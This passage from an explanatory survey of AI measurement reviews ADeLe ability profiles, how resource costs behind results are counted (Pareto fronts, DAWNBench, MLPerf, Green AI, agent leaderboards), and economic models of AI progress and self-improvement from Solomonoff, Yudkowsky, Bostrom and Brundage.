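The profiles also have weaknesses. A question rated level 5 on both science and logic counts toward the science curve, so a model may lose science points because of weak logic. The curve fit also includes an artificial data point, a zero chance of success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. Ability estimates beyond level 5 depend heavily on this assumption because the battery contains few questions there. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and most of the battery is presumably too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. The scales have no upper limit, but using their upper part requires writing harder questions.

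Zhou and colleagues also left out half of the 14 abilities, including memory and planning, because they kept only those that suited text-based language models. That was reasonable for chatbots in early 2025, but planning and memory matter much more for today's agents, which work on a task for hours.

### Predicting success on new questions

ADeLe's biggest improvement on the earlier atlases is that its links between benchmarks and abilities can be tested and found wrong. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor that uses only a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

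One measure of the predictor was AUROC, the probability that it rated a question the tested model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one that model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictor averaged 0.84, the same as a language model specially trained on the text of the questions. Training that language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip, once the ratings existed.

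The ratings helped more on unfamiliar material. When Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training data, the predictor scored 0.81 and the specially trained model 0.79. When they left out whole benchmarks, the predictor fell to 0.75 and the competing methods did considerably worse. The predictor's probabilities were still accurate to within about four percentage points on average. The drop in score was largest for the reasoning models, which have since become standard.

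Microsoft reports the result as about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This may be a simplified description of the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. If so, 88% is not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

This is evidence that the ratings capture something about the questions, and the earlier mappings had nothing comparable. But it supports the 18 scales as a group better than it supports each one. Zhou and colleagues found that six scales predicted nearly as well as all 18, and that learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. The predictor could be relying largely on overall difficulty, in which case it would work well even if some labels were wrong.

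*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Thomson Reuters, used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small, varied sample of a benchmark's questions. By testing a model on 0.25% of the questions in a large collection of benchmarks, the group could estimate its full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Unlike methods based on item response theory, this one doesn't need results from earlier models.

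### Follow-ups in 2026

*Nature* published Zhou and colleagues' paper on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Other researchers had already begun to build on it. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in work on measuring *propensities*, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

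Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, returned to the question of where people belong on the map. They want each level to stand for a share of the world's population, by the formula

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do a level-1 question and one in 1,000 a level-3 question. If another scale turned out to have a base of 4, level 3 there would mean one person in 64, and a model at level 3 on both would be far more exceptional on the first. Romero and colleagues therefore estimate B separately for each scale. People then occupy a range of positions on the map, which removes the fixed line at 100%.

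Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimated how it would do. They took published results from school tests and other samples, described the people tested to a language model, and asked it to extrapolate to everyone. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the errors were low for the best versions of the method. No such check exists for the last step, to all of humanity, which includes many people whom such tests rarely reach. Their finding that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than on other scales is plausible, but the exact levels depend on one language model's estimates.

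Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied the method to the economists' question about jobs. They wrote rubrics for their own list of 18 abilities, which restores memory and adds the management of attention and goals, and used them to profile six AI systems. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability is to their work. This divides the labor better than the earlier matrices did, because employees know what their jobs demand and don't have to guess what AI can do. When a new model comes out, only the AI profiles need updating.

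Prunty and colleagues also discuss the apparent circularity of using a language model to rate the questions that test language models. They respond that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts. This means that models do not set their own standards, but the rater can still miss a subtle demand for the same reason the tested models do, which would make the question look easier than it is.

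The final scores rank how well AI systems suit an activity, but do not show whether any system is good enough. Employees rated how important each ability is, but nobody measured the level each job requires. Suppose a job needs level 2 on two equally important abilities. A system with levels 5 and 1 gets the same weighted average as one with levels 3 and 3, but only the second can do the job. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which uses of AI to try first, and still expect employers to run the trial.

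## Counting the costs behind a result

An employer who uses Prunty and colleagues' scores to choose an AI system also has to pay for it, connect it to other software and have someone check its work. In 2018, Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage, Dafoe, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo argued that anyone measuring AI progress should count such costs, which they called its *neglected dimensions*, alongside performance.

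One of their examples was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that programs learn to read. After 2014, researchers kept publishing MNIST systems that made more errors than people do, although earlier systems had already reached the human level. These later systems show no progress on a chart of error rates over time, which leaves out any savings in computing or power that some of them may have made.

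### The eight resources

The paper lists eight resources that an AI system can use up. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, a 2022 revision of the paper, gives an example of each:

| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, measurements, queries | Traffic information for a self-driving car |
| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and preferences that people supply | A user's statement of how bad each kind of spam-filter mistake is |
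| Software | The main algorithm, its libraries, the operating system | The libraries behind a planning program |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone's 3D radar |
| Manipulation | Human help while the system is in use or in training | Recalibrating a robot by hand |
| Computation | Processor use by all the components | Comparing each new case with every stored one |
| Network | Communication | Keeping a fleet of delivery drones online |
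| Time | Calendar time, including waiting | The weeks an assistant needs to find patterns in a user's habits |

Calendar time is separate from computation and labor because extra money often can't shorten it. An assistant that needs to observe four weekends has to wait four weeks, unless its makers can use old records or a simulation.

Some resources could go under more than one heading. When people label messages for a spam filter, for example, the result is data but the work is human. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept this as long as every resource is counted somewhere. The revision adds two resources, the size of the finished system and its energy use. It leaves out fairness, privacy and transparency, which have more to do with trust than with resources. Chollet's 2019 measure of learning efficiency counts only two of the eight, knowledge (as priors) and data (as experience).

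### One number for each user

If a user can put a value on performance and a price on each resource, a *utility function* combines them:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σ C_x(r_x)

Here ψ is the system's performance and B(ψ) is the benefit the user gets from it. The sum runs over the resources, where r_x is the amount of resource x that the system uses and C_x is what that amount costs this user.

Suppose one spam filter sorts 99% of messages correctly and costs €5,000 a month to run, while another sorts 97% correctly and costs €500. Each mistake costs the user €0.50. For a company that receives a million messages a month, mistakes would cost €5,000 with the more accurate filter and €15,000 with the other, so the totals including running costs would be €10,000 and €15,500. For a small office that receives 20,000 messages, the totals would be €5,100 and €800. The more accurate filter would save the company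 money but cost the office more, so whether it represents progress depends on how many messages its user receives.

### Costs over a system's life

A research paper usually describes a system once, but its users may install it thousands of times and adapt it to new purposes. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore write the total cost as

C + Σ C^j

where C is the cost of conceiving and building the system, and C^j is the cost of applying it for user or purpose j. Their example is speech recognition. Early systems needed hours of customization for each user, and later ones worked for almost anyone.

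Suppose one speech recognizer costs 100 to build and 10 to adapt for each use, while a more general one costs 400 to build and 1 to adapt. Their total costs for n uses are equal when 100 + 10n = 400 + n, or n ≈ 33.3, so the specialized system is cheaper up to 33 uses and the general one from 34. At 1,000 uses, the average cost per use is 10.1 for the specialized system and 1.4 for the general one. Comparing only the building costs would make the general system look four times as expensive.

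Other people can also bear part of the cost. When a company replaces its call center staff with an automated phone line, it saves wages, but its customers lose time and patience. The revision also mentions navigation systems and assistants that leave their users less able to manage without them. A full account would include these costs, though there is no obvious way to price them.

### Pareto fronts

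Often nobody knows the users' utility functions, or the users disagree, but some systems can still be ruled out. If one filter makes fewer mistakes than another and costs less, nobody has a reason to choose the other. The remaining systems form the *Pareto front*, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without losing on another.

It isn't always possible to get a score between those of two systems on the front at a cost between theirs. Suppose system A scores 40 and costs 2 to build, and system B scores 80 and costs 10. Using each half the time gives an average score of 60, but this requires building both, which costs 12, more than B alone. With a budget of 6, the best available score is still 40. The front is therefore a staircase that stays flat at 40 until the budget reaches 10, then jumps to 80.

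The answer changes when the work divides into parts that each need their own training, such as a set of Atari games. A researcher could then train A's method on half of the games and B's on the other half. This would have a cost of 6 and a score of 60, so the front is a straight line between the two systems.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the front to define three kinds of progress:

- A new system moves the front outward for users who actually exist. A free filter that lets every message through is technically on the front, since nothing is cheaper, but no user wants it.
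- A new technique falls slightly short of the front but is more flexible. Adjusting its settings gives users a range of trade-offs that previously required several different techniques.
- A new technique falls slightly short of the front but works very differently from the leading ones, so it may offer a way forward if they stall.

Only the first criterion is easy to check. The third is a sensible reason to keep funding unfashionable research, and neural networks were once unfashionable. But almost anyone with an underperforming method can argue that it is different and nearly good enough.

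### Go programs

DeepMind's Go programs were the first case study. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the professionals they played, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 straight online games against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

The comparison covered playing strength, computation and human input. It measured human input by the rating of the players that a program learned from, which is an odd choice because the rating reflects the players' skill, not how much work they did. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the Pareto front. AlphaGo Fan was off the front because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, used less computation and needed no human games.

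AlphaZero was not on the front either, although many people considered it a breakthrough. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute that reputation to its generality, because the other programs could play only Go. The life-cycle formula can account for this generality by spreading the development cost of a method that plays three games over three uses.

The result is less certain than it looks. The 2022 revision replaced AlphaGo Lee with Master on the front, although none of the programs had changed. Both versions also had to convert different chips into a common unit, counting one second-generation TPU (Google's own AI chip) as 36 graphics processors (GPUs) or 180 ordinary processors (CPUs). *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early AlphaGo needed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs to play a single game. At the implied five CPUs per GPU, that equals 3,320 CPUs. If a GPU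 were worth 20 CPUs on this kind of work, the total would be 7,520.

The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the computation used to generate the practice games that Master, Zero and AlphaZero played against themselves. According to the revision, this was most of the computation behind all three programs, but the comparison excluded it because only the AlphaZero paper specified the amount. The revised front therefore does not count most of the computation behind either of its members.

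### Atari programs

The other case study in 2018 covered twenty papers on programs that learn to play Atari games. The papers regularly reported only data, computation and performance, and just three gave complete information on computation. None reported hardware costs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues filled the gaps with rough estimates based on the type of method or on comparisons in later papers.

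They found a front made up of Reactor, a fast learner from DeepMind, ES FF, which uses evolution strategies, and Best Linear, a simple early method. They also found that researchers had largely ignored computation at first and had recently become more interested in efficiency. The revision gives figures for each system, including these:

| System | Year | Computation (CPU-days) | Median normalized score |
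|---|---|---|---|
| Best Linear | 2012 | 17 | 14 |
| Nature DQN | 2015 | 40 | 93 |
| A3C, one day of training | 2016 | 1 | 79 |
| ES FF, one hour of training | 2017 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Reactor, 500 million frames | 2017 | 4 | 292 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 40 | 232 |

The scores come from tests with different starting conditions and numbers of games, so small gaps mean little. But on these figures, Best Linear shouldn't be on the front, since ES FF scored higher with far less computation.

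The computation column has problems too. The revision lists ES FF as one worker that processed a billion frames in an hour, which is about 280,000 frames a second. More likely, many processors shared the work and the table counts only the elapsed time. Reactor's figure of 4 CPU-days likewise leaves out its ten or more parallel workers. The table lists Rainbow's ten days on a GPU as 40 CPU-days, but the rate used for the other systems gives 50. Reactor would stay on the front even with a corrected figure because it has the highest score, but readers can't tell from the table how efficient it was.

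### Objections and replies

Missing data was an obstacle in every case study. For ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark added in the revision, some papers gave training time and others gave the number of operations needed to process an image, so the figures weren't comparable. Even less data was available for voice assistants. The makers of Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant published no resource figures directly, so the revision could not draw a front for these assistants.

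Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps weaken their examples and that researchers may see extra reporting as a burden. They reply that researchers had also neglected fairness a few years earlier, and it now has a wide range of technical measures. Research on *cost-sensitive learning*, which treats some errors as worse than others, had followed a similar path. This is a good argument that reporting habits can change, but it doesn't make the estimates in the case studies more reliable.

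There is also no agreed way to weight the eight resources. Users can do without one by choosing from the front themselves, which works well with two or three dimensions, as in the case studies. It works much less well with all eight resources, because a system drops off the front only if another system does at least as well on every dimension. If twenty systems had unrelated rankings on performance and one resource, three or four of them would be on the front on average. With performance and all eight resources, about nineteen would be, and a front that excludes so few systems doesn't help users choose. Real costs tend to rise together, which makes the problem less extreme.

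### DAWNBench and MLPerf

Computer systems researchers had already found a simpler way to combine performance and resource use. They fixed the performance and compared the resources needed to reach it. DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers announced in November 2017, measured the time needed to train a system to a set accuracy and, for systems on rented cloud computers, the cost in dollars. It also measured the time and cost of using the trained model. DAWNBench can't have taken the idea from the 2018 paper, because that paper cites DAWNBench.

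A fixed accuracy target matters because many tricks that speed up training make the final model worse. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports how long entries took to train an ImageNet classifier that included the right label among its first five guesses for 93% of the test images. The best entries took under 30 minutes in April 2018, and the time later fell to under 3 minutes.

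Coleman and colleagues also checked whether the measure was sound. When they repeated the leading entries, the training time usually varied by less than 14%, so a twofold difference in speed is clearly real, but a 10% lead could be luck. Some entries didn't reach the target in every run, and one reached it in only three of five. The fast models did nearly as well as ordinary ones on 2,864 new photographs, which suggests that their makers hadn't simply tuned them to the test images.

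MLPerf, which launched later in 2018 and shares several of DAWNBench's creators, adopted the same measure. The main difference, as Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, is that MLPerf's main division fixes the model and much of the training procedure. DAWNBench let entrants use any model, which encouraged new ideas but made it hard to tell whether a faster time came from a better method or a better chip. Fixing these makes comparisons of hardware and software fairer but leaves out progress in the models themselves.

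Time is also a poor stand-in for the other resources, because a record-setting run can use more computation than a slower one. Training is faster when many chips work on large batches of images at once, but the model then needs more passes through the data. In Mattson and colleagues' example, an image classifier needs about 64 passes with batches of about 4,000 images and more than 80 with batches of about 16,000, which takes roughly 30% more computation.

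MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind MLPerf, reported results for 95 systems from 24 organizations in June 2026. NVIDIA lists its times from that round along with the number of chips used. Its test with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, and its test with the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B took 7.43 minutes on 512. The DeepSeek run finished in less than a third of the time but used about 276 GPU-hours, compared with 63 for the GPT-OSS run.

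Reporting of energy use has developed more slowly. In 2025, when Lenovo submitted its first power measurements, the head of MLPerf called energy efficiency an issue "in need of accurate measurement" (MLCommons, 2025). In November 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's new chips did over ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. That figure is NVIDIA's own and comes from a newer MLPerf test.

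*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that DAWNBench's data could no longer be used as a source after March 2020 and names MLPerf as the best replacement. But MLPerf's main result is a time, so the switch meant losing a public record of how many dollars it took to reach a fixed accuracy.

### Green AI

Schwartz and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted every paper to report efficiency, not just competition entries. They called research that uses massive computation to get better results *Red AI*, and research that gets new results without increasing computation *Green AI*. They thought Red AI dominated the field and shut out researchers with small budgets, though they didn't object to it as such.

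"Green AI" (2019) sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to see whether they aimed for accuracy or efficiency. Better accuracy was the main contribution in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The share at NeurIPS was 55%, but many of those papers were theoretical work on how fast a method learns.

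Their formula for the cost of a result R is

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of experiments run to find good settings. Doubling all three makes the result eight times as expensive. The last factor is the easiest to hide, because a paper may describe only the final model. In one search for a better network design, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks.

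Schwartz and colleagues recommended measuring the work in *floating point operations*, the basic additions and multiplications that a program performs, because the count is the same in every laboratory. Carbon emissions depend on the local power supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of the work. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has more parameters than its successor ResNet but performs far fewer operations. Counting operations can also show when a small gain in accuracy took much more computation. Going from ResNet to the later ResNeXt raised the count by almost 35% and accuracy by half a percentage point.

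The count ignores memory use, as Schwartz and colleagues admit, and depends on how well the program is written. It also leaves out human work. It is therefore a good way to compare two methods, but buyers choosing a system need more information.

Their paper doesn't cite the 2018 paper and shares no authors with it, so they reached the idea independently. Their version, known as Green AI, has been more influential. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review, treats their formulation as the standard starting point and finds that later work has moved from measuring computation toward measuring energy, carbon and the whole life cycle. This shift brings later work closer to the full accounting that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted.

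### Agent leaderboards

AI agents made the cost of using a model harder to ignore, because an agent can call a language model hundreds of times on one task. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarizes Kapoor and colleagues' argument that a leaderboard based on accuracy alone encourages developers to chase tiny gains with unlimited calls. Its benchmark follows their advice by recording the cost of each task next to the result.

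*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies the Pareto front to several agent benchmarks. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that turns the model into an agent. The leaderboard lists the accuracy and cost of each entry's best run and whether the entry is on the front. Using the best run makes an entry look better than it would in practice, because a customer gets an ordinary run and a developer who made five attempts paid for all five.

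*JIT-Agent* (2026) makes such a comparison for software that adapts an agent's scaffold to each task. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the software scored 85.1 on a search benchmark at $0.066 per case. The best fixed scaffold scored 4.7 points lower and cost about twice as much, at $0.131 per case. The front in this comparison is a staircase, the same shape that the 2018 paper used for the Go programs.

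A front drawn from a few hundred tasks can look more precise than it is. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analyzed 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that 27 of the 35 steps along the fronts of seven benchmarks could be due to chance. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, the leading run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but there were too few tasks to establish that it was really less accurate. Someone with a limited budget would have good reason to try the cheaper agent first. Srinivasan also warns that the reported costs may be inconsistent.

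### Costs that still go unrecorded

As of late 2026, these measures cover computation better than any other resource, as a price, a number of tokens or a training time. MLPerf results also identify the hardware. But the provider sets the price of a model call, which covers some mixture of computation, hardware, network and profit, and may be below cost. The price is also a poor measure of C, the cost of building the model.

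Scores rarely appear with the data, knowledge, software effort, calendar time and human manipulation behind them. An agent's developers may spend months writing instructions for one benchmark, and the leaderboard will show only the cost of the final run. The early training competitions had the same gap. Entries to DAWNBench and the first MLPerf round ran between 1.6 and more than 1,400 times as fast as the reference programs. Some of the speedup came from using up to 640 processors, and some from teams of engineers at companies such as Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Neither benchmark's measure of training time included the engineers' hours.

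## Models of progress from compute, data and effort

MLPerf does not count the hours engineers spend producing its results, although their work is one reason the results improve. A model of progress treats such inputs as causes and calculates how fast AI should improve as compute, data and research effort grow. AI can itself do research, which complicates the calculation because the output of the process can become one of its inputs.

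### Solomonoff's equations

Long before machines could do much research, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down a model of this feedback. It begins when a machine can solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Its owners can then copy it, and the copies can join the people who work on making computers cheaper. The model has two equations:

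dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price.

The first equation makes the community grow faster when computing is cheap. The second makes computing get cheaper faster when the community is large. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, the rate he assumed for the 1980s, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the equations gives

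dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth of c depends on c squared, c eventually doubles faster and faster and reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the time less than five times as long. With R = 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years and about 12 times after ten. It passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before c reaches infinity.

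Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R = 0.1 and puts the infinity around 2036. The date also assumes that somebody has worked out the software by then. Solomonoff thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take from one to 50 years.

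He didn't believe the infinite result, because an infinity usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. After finishing the paper, he added that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and his estimate of the machines needed too high by at least as much. Fewer machines might be needed because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other.

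The second equation is the weak point because it implies that ten times as many researchers make computers improve ten times as fast, however advanced the computers already are. If improvements become harder to find, the feedback is weaker and there may be no infinity.

### Returns on reinvestment

Solomonoff's machines are about as capable as human scientists, but more numerous. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned that claim into a question about returns, asking how much further improvement each improvement makes possible when an AI works on improving itself.

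Yudkowsky illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If an AI makes one unit of improvement, which enables k more, which enable k² more, and so on, the total never exceeds 2 when k = 0.5. With k = 1.1, it is about 57 after 20 rounds, and with k = 2.3 it is about 13 million. The length of a round matters too, since 20 rounds of building chip factories take much longer than 20 rounds of rewriting software.

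He described three positions on k:

- **Below 1.** Most search problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so work w produces an improvement of log(w). If 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement, reinvesting them gives log(1,003), or 3.001, and the process has practically stopped.
- **Slightly above 1.** The world economy has long grown at a roughly exponential rate by reinvesting its own output, and AI would gradually speed this up.
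- **Far above 1.** People have never been able to enlarge their brains or rewrite their own mental algorithms. An AI could do both, quickly, so its growth could be much steeper than anything in human history.

Yudkowsky leaned toward the third, but the historical evidence he collected is inconclusive. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. But Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computation. Intel needed exponentially growing investment to keep improving its processors, though computing power doubled faster than the investment did. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky suspected that the amount of real progress per year hardly changes.

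These facts are consistent because they describe returns on different kinds of input. Yudkowsky therefore proposed replacing curves over time with causal models. A model of computer chess, for example, would calculate playing strength from computing power and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms. He objected on the same grounds to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, into an era of machines far smarter than people. If engineers cause that growth, faster engineers should speed it up. Brundage wanted models based on effort for the same reason.

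Yudkowsky asked the parties to the dispute to write down their curves and the historical observations that would prove them wrong, but he didn't fit any curves himself.

### Bostrom's relation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom condensed the question into one formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Progress is fast when optimization power is high and recalcitrance is low.

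Suppose that a system does all the work of improving itself, so that its optimization power equals its intelligence, which starts at 1. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance as intelligence (I) rises:

| Recalcitrance | Year 1 | Year 1.8 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (2/I) | 2 | 10 | Infinite since year 2 | – |
| Stays at 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
| Rises (2 × I) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 |

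All three systems begin with a recalcitrance of 2 and improve at the same speed on the first day, so early progress would hardly help an observer tell them apart. Solomonoff's model behaves like the top row once c is large, because the same money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably stay steady or fall around human-level AI, while optimization power would rise. It would rise first because the technology would attract investment, and later because the system would do more of the work itself. He called the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself the *crossover*, and concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

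*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) points out that *Superintelligence* gives no units for any of the three quantities. Without units, the formula comes close to defining recalcitrance as whatever makes the equation balance. The paper also shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear, as in the bottom row. Recalcitrance could easily rise this way if researchers make the easy discoveries first.

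Benthall then tried to work out the recalcitrance of prediction, an important ability. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfect calculation, hardware limits speed, and a system can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data. Benthall concluded that a system could not go far by rewriting its own code, and would need hardware and data from outside. The argument usefully brought data into a debate that was mostly about software. But these limits constrain growth only when a system gets near them, and Benthall didn't estimate how far AI systems were from them.

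One reason to expect low recalcitrance was that a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet or buy much more hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, questions why developers would have left such easy gains unused until then. Experience with language models supports this objection, since their developers trained them on much of the internet well before the models could do research.

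The guide also applies the idea of a crossover to Google. If search became 10% faster and employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, Google's next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast, so a company can use its own product every day and still be far from crossover.

Data on effort and progress could in principle show whether recalcitrance is rising or falling, but they are hard to interpret. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that the price of computing fell steadily while production grew exponentially, so the falling price may reflect growing effort rather than low recalcitrance. In renewable energy, government funding rose steeply around 1980 and later fell, yet the progress curves in the reading group's guide are strikingly straight, so either funding is a poor measure of effort or progress depended on something else.

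### Brundage's four links between hardware and software

Brundage thought that Bostrom's formula could be extended, but that it was better suited to studying catastrophic risks than to questions such as which jobs AI would change. Models like Bostrom's tend to begin with a system that is already as capable as a person in some fields. Brundage wanted a model that would work for the AI of 2015, and began with how hardware and software interact:

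1. Faster hardware raises the level of performance that a given algorithm can reach. Faster processors, for instance, let researchers train larger neural networks on more data.
2. Better software makes more hardware usable. Google's DistBelief split the training of one network across a large cluster of computers.
3. Either one can make a system faster at the same level of performance. A better algorithm does this on fixed hardware, and faster hardware does it with a fixed algorithm.
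4. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and so find better algorithms sooner.

The fourth link makes it difficult to separate the contributions of hardware and software. If a team finds a better training method by running 5,000 experiments, the improvement is in the software, but the team needed the computers to find it. Brundage cited Grace's measurements comparing the two contributions in several fields, and wanted a model to treat hardware as a separate input whose future growth is uncertain.

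Brundage wrote of "states of the art" in the plural and recommended reporting each result with the hardware, data and human tuning behind it. Spam filtering, for example, could then have a separate state of the art for an office with only 200 labeled messages.

### Human input and research effort

In Brundage's framework, a result deserves less credit when people have tuned the system for that particular task. DeepMind's DQN impressed researchers in 2015 because it learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each one. The skill of the people matters as well as their number, so a system that an ordinary user can set up represents more progress than one that needs a graduate student's help to reach the same score.

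Brundage described the relationship as inversely proportional. Taken literally, that would give infinite credit to a system that nobody tuned, so it is better read as the direction of the relationship than as a formula. It also holds only if everything else is equal, since people can work with a machine to reach a result that neither could reach alone.

Researchers' work is a cause of progress. Brundage suggested measuring this work in *quality-adjusted research years*, a unit he took from Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick's 2014 attempt to estimate the size of the AI field. Ten ordinary researchers working for two years supply 20 such years. If a model counts an exceptional researcher as five ordinary ones, that person adds another ten in the same time.

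Adjusting for researcher quality is the difficult part. If analysts rate researchers by the progress they make, effort will explain progress by definition, and the model can't be tested. They would need to base the ratings on something known beforehand, such as training or experience. Funding is easier to measure, and studies of clean energy have used it as a stand-in for effort, but it can also rise because the same people are paid more.

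### Integration and demand

Brundage arranged what to measure in a hierarchy, with tasks at the bottom, abilities such as language and perception in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. He adapted it from Hernández-Orallo's comparison of AI's subfields with human abilities. A forecaster could extrapolate progress on each ability separately. But in 2015 many people thought that the subfields were advancing quickly while systems combining them were not, so the model also needed to include the effort of integrating the subfields.

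Brundage proposed representing the effect of combining abilities as interactions between them, an idea from research on human intelligence. An interaction is positive if having one ability strengthens another, and negative if combining them weakens either. Suppose a delivery robot finds the right door 95% of the time and handles the conversation there properly 95% of the time. If the two are independent, both go well on about 90% of deliveries. If sharing one small computer lowers each rate to 85%, both go well on only about 72%.

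Many jobs bundle abilities in this way, so integration is important for forecasting how AI will affect work. Brundage reviewed several theories of which work machines could take over. One listed social intelligence, creative intelligence, and perception and manipulation as bottlenecks. All the theories described a particular moment, and none allowed for faster hardware or better integration.

Brundage added demand to the model when applying it to work. An employer cares about a system's price, how much effort it takes to adapt to each job, and how badly it can fail. A system that outperforms people in almost every case but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake may be worthless to a company that fears lawsuits. The cost of a robot's sensors and motors also matters, as does the amount of training data, which varies by type of work.

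Brundage described the structure of a model but gave no equations or fitted parameters. He didn't estimate how much any of the four links contributes, how much a year of research adds, or how large the interactions between abilities are, so the paper couldn't be used to calculate when a job would become automatable. It is useful as a list of variables for checking other models, and most models with equations include only two or three of them.

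### The ideas production function

Economists already had a way to turn such variables into equations. A *production function* calculates output from inputs, and an *ideas production function* does this for research. A common version in the theory of economic growth is

growth rate of T = θ · S^λ / T^β

where T is the level of technology and S is research effort. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as technology advances, and θ is a constant. This gives Bostrom's two quantities a measurable form, with S^λ in the role of effort and T^β in the role of resistance.

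If λ = 1 and β = 2, technology eventually grows by about 10% a year when effort grows by 20% a year, and progress slows down if effort stops growing. If the technology does the research itself, so that S rises in proportion to T, the growth rate becomes proportional to T^(λ−β). It then rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β therefore serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's k, although when it is below 1, technology still grows without limit, at a falling rate.

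Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied a simpler production function to historical data on AI:

Y = q · K^0.2 · L^0.8

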